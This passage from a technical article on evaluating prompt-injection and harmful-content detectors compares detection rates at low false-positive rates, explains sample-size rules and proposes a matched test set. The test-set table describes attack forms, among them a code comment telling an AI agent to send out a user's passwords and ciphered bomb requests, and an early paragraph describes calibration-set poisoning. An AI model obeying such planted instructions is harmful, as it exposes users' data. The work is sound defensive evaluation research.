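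Operators also have to protect the calibration sample. If attackers can add their own messages to it, labeled as harmless, they can raise the threshold for everyone in the slice. Bista and colleagues list this kind of poisoning among the threats their guarantee doesn't cover.

The objection is most convincing for severe harms. If one missed message could contribute to a catastrophe, an operator has good reason to keep the same strict threshold for every slice and respond more gently to flags instead.

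### How much detectors catch at a very low false-positive rate

A strict limit on false alarms is useful only if the detector still catches something. PromptShield, the benchmark and detector by Jacob and colleagues, drew attention to this in 2025. The table shows the share of attacks caught at four false-positive rates:

| Detector | AUC | At 1% FPR | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
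| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield, 184 million parameters | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |

AUC predicts these results poorly. The two versions of PromptShield differ by only 0.022 in AUC, but the larger one caught more than twice as many attacks at an FPR of 1%. The smaller one caught no attacks at an FPR of 0.05%, because too many harmless texts scored at the very top of its range.

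The figures are somewhat optimistic because Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same data on which they measured the results. They write that they should have used separate data.

Increasing the PromptShield training set from 1,000 to 20,000 examples raised the true positive rate from 28% to 65% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Adding ordinary conversations to it greatly reduced false alarms on conversations. Adding harmless poems and ciphers might also reduce them on constrained writing, but PromptShield has no such category.

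Newer detectors catch more attacks at the same false positive rate, at least on some tests. Liu compared detectors at a false positive rate of 1% on two collections of tool outputs. The original PromptGuard caught 9.5% of the attacks in one and 2.9% in the other. The larger version of its successor caught 69.4% and 57.9%, and a 2026 detector from Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% and 100%.

The gains don't carry over to every kind of text. On BIPIA, a set of emails, tables and code questions, the newer Prompt Guard caught 10.4% and Horizon-Labs 37.7%. PIGuard, whose training data included 1,116 full examples from BIPIA, caught 95.1% there but only 2.1% in the first collection of tool outputs.

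Liu reports results at a false positive rate of 1%, ten times the 0.1% at which PromptShield had a detection rate of 65.3%. Each of his collections has between 339 and 1,533 harmless tool outputs, too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### How many harmless texts a test needs

If a detector flags none of n harmless texts, its true FPR could still be above zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give a simple rule for this, which they wrote for surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. With 95% confidence, the true rate is at most about

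3 / n

for n above 30. The reason is that a detector with an FPR of 3 / n would have only about a 5% chance of getting through n texts without an alarm.

| Harmless texts tested, none flagged | The FPR is probably below |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |

To show that a detector flags fewer than 0.1% of acrostics, a tester needs to run it on about 3,000 acrostics without a false alarm, because the upper limit on the false alarm rate is then about 3 divided by the number of texts. Testing five kinds of writing this way takes 15,000 texts. Some researchers use a slightly more cautious interval, which replaces the 3 with about 3.7. Revankar and colleagues found no alarms in 1,489 responses, which puts the upper limit at 0.2% by the simple rule and 0.25% by the more cautious interval.

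The 3,000 texts are a minimum. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, would have a 78% chance of flagging at least one of them. After one false alarm, the tester would need about 4,750 texts in total to support the same claim. With 20,000 texts, a detector could raise up to 12 false alarms and still pass, and that detector would have about a 79% chance of passing.

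The texts also have to differ from one another. Three thousand birthday acrostics made from one template, with only the name changed, are closer to one text than to 3,000. A tester who can't find enough varied lipograms can start with 300 and claim only that the false alarm rate is below 1%.

### A test set for constrained writing

No public test seems to cover the kinds of writing discussed here, but a small team could build one. Each harmless item needs a harmful partner with the same form and a similar theme, as in SingGuard's matched pairs. It also needs a plain version, with the same content but without the constraint or disguise:

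| Slice | Harmless item | Matched harmful item | Plain version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrostics | A poem whose initials spell a child's name | A poem whose initials spell a stolen password | The poem without the pattern, followed by the name or password |
| Lipograms | A request without the letter e for a story about a fox | A request without the letter e for help stealing a car | Both requests in ordinary English |
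| Fictional ciphers | A detective story with a coded note about a meeting | The same story with a coded request for bomb instructions | The stories with the notes decoded |
| Code comments | "Do not edit below this line" | A comment telling an AI agent to send out a user's passwords | The same instructions outside any code |
| Mixed-language text | A request in Spanish and English for a cake recipe | A request in the same mixture for stolen card numbers | Both requests in English only and in Spanish only |

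The mixed-language slice should include Persian, Hindi and other languages that need invisible characters, so that it fairly tests a filter for those characters.

The set should also include the template-only condition that Zhang and colleagues used, in which plain text follows a sentence announcing hidden or encoded content. Each topic then appears in six forms, with harmless and harmful versions of the plain, template-only and constrained text. Comparing them shows whether a detector reacts to the constraint, the announcement or the harm.

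Zhang and colleagues used 100 items in each condition, which gives the harm gap a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points either way. With 300 items, the margin is at most about 8 points. A reasonable plan for each slice is 300 topics in all six forms, plus another 2,700 harmless constrained texts to measure the FPR. That makes 4,500 texts per slice, or 22,500 in all. If a language model gives the verdicts, the tester should also run part of the test twice, because repeating a condition changed Zhang and colleagues' gaps by 0.01 to 0.06.

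Reliable labels are easier to get for these tests than for most safety tests, because the person who writes an acrostic or a cipher knows what it hides. A majority vote of language models, as in *SingGuard-NSFA*, could help label borderline themes. But models that tend to flag ciphers might all mislabel the same puzzle, so people should check any label that differs from the writer's.

The harmless texts should come from many sources, including published puzzles, open-source programs and volunteers' own poems. A test written entirely by one language model could miss false alarms like those Shire and Kim found on prompts from public collections. Very famous works are a poor choice because a model may have memorised them.

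A tester should report the results for each slice, with no overall score in their place. These invented figures show why:

| Slice | Harmless flagged: plain | Harmless flagged: template only | Harmless flagged: constrained | Harmful flagged: constrained | Harm gap: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrostics | 0.1% | 0.1% | 4% | 84% | 0.80 |
| Fictional ciphers | 0.1% | 25% | 30% | 90% | 0.60 |
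| Code comments | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 20% | 0.20 |

Most false alarms on ciphers come from text that announces the cipher, so the developers should add harmless announcements to the training data before they work on decoding. The detector has its lowest false alarm rate on code comments, but only because it also misses most attacks there. For acrostics, the developers could try a higher threshold and see how much of the 84% they lose.

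Developers should choose the threshold using half of the texts and measure how it performs on the other half. The team that builds the test set should also keep part of it private. Otherwise developers will eventually train on all of it, and a good score will be weak evidence that the detector handles new writing correctly.
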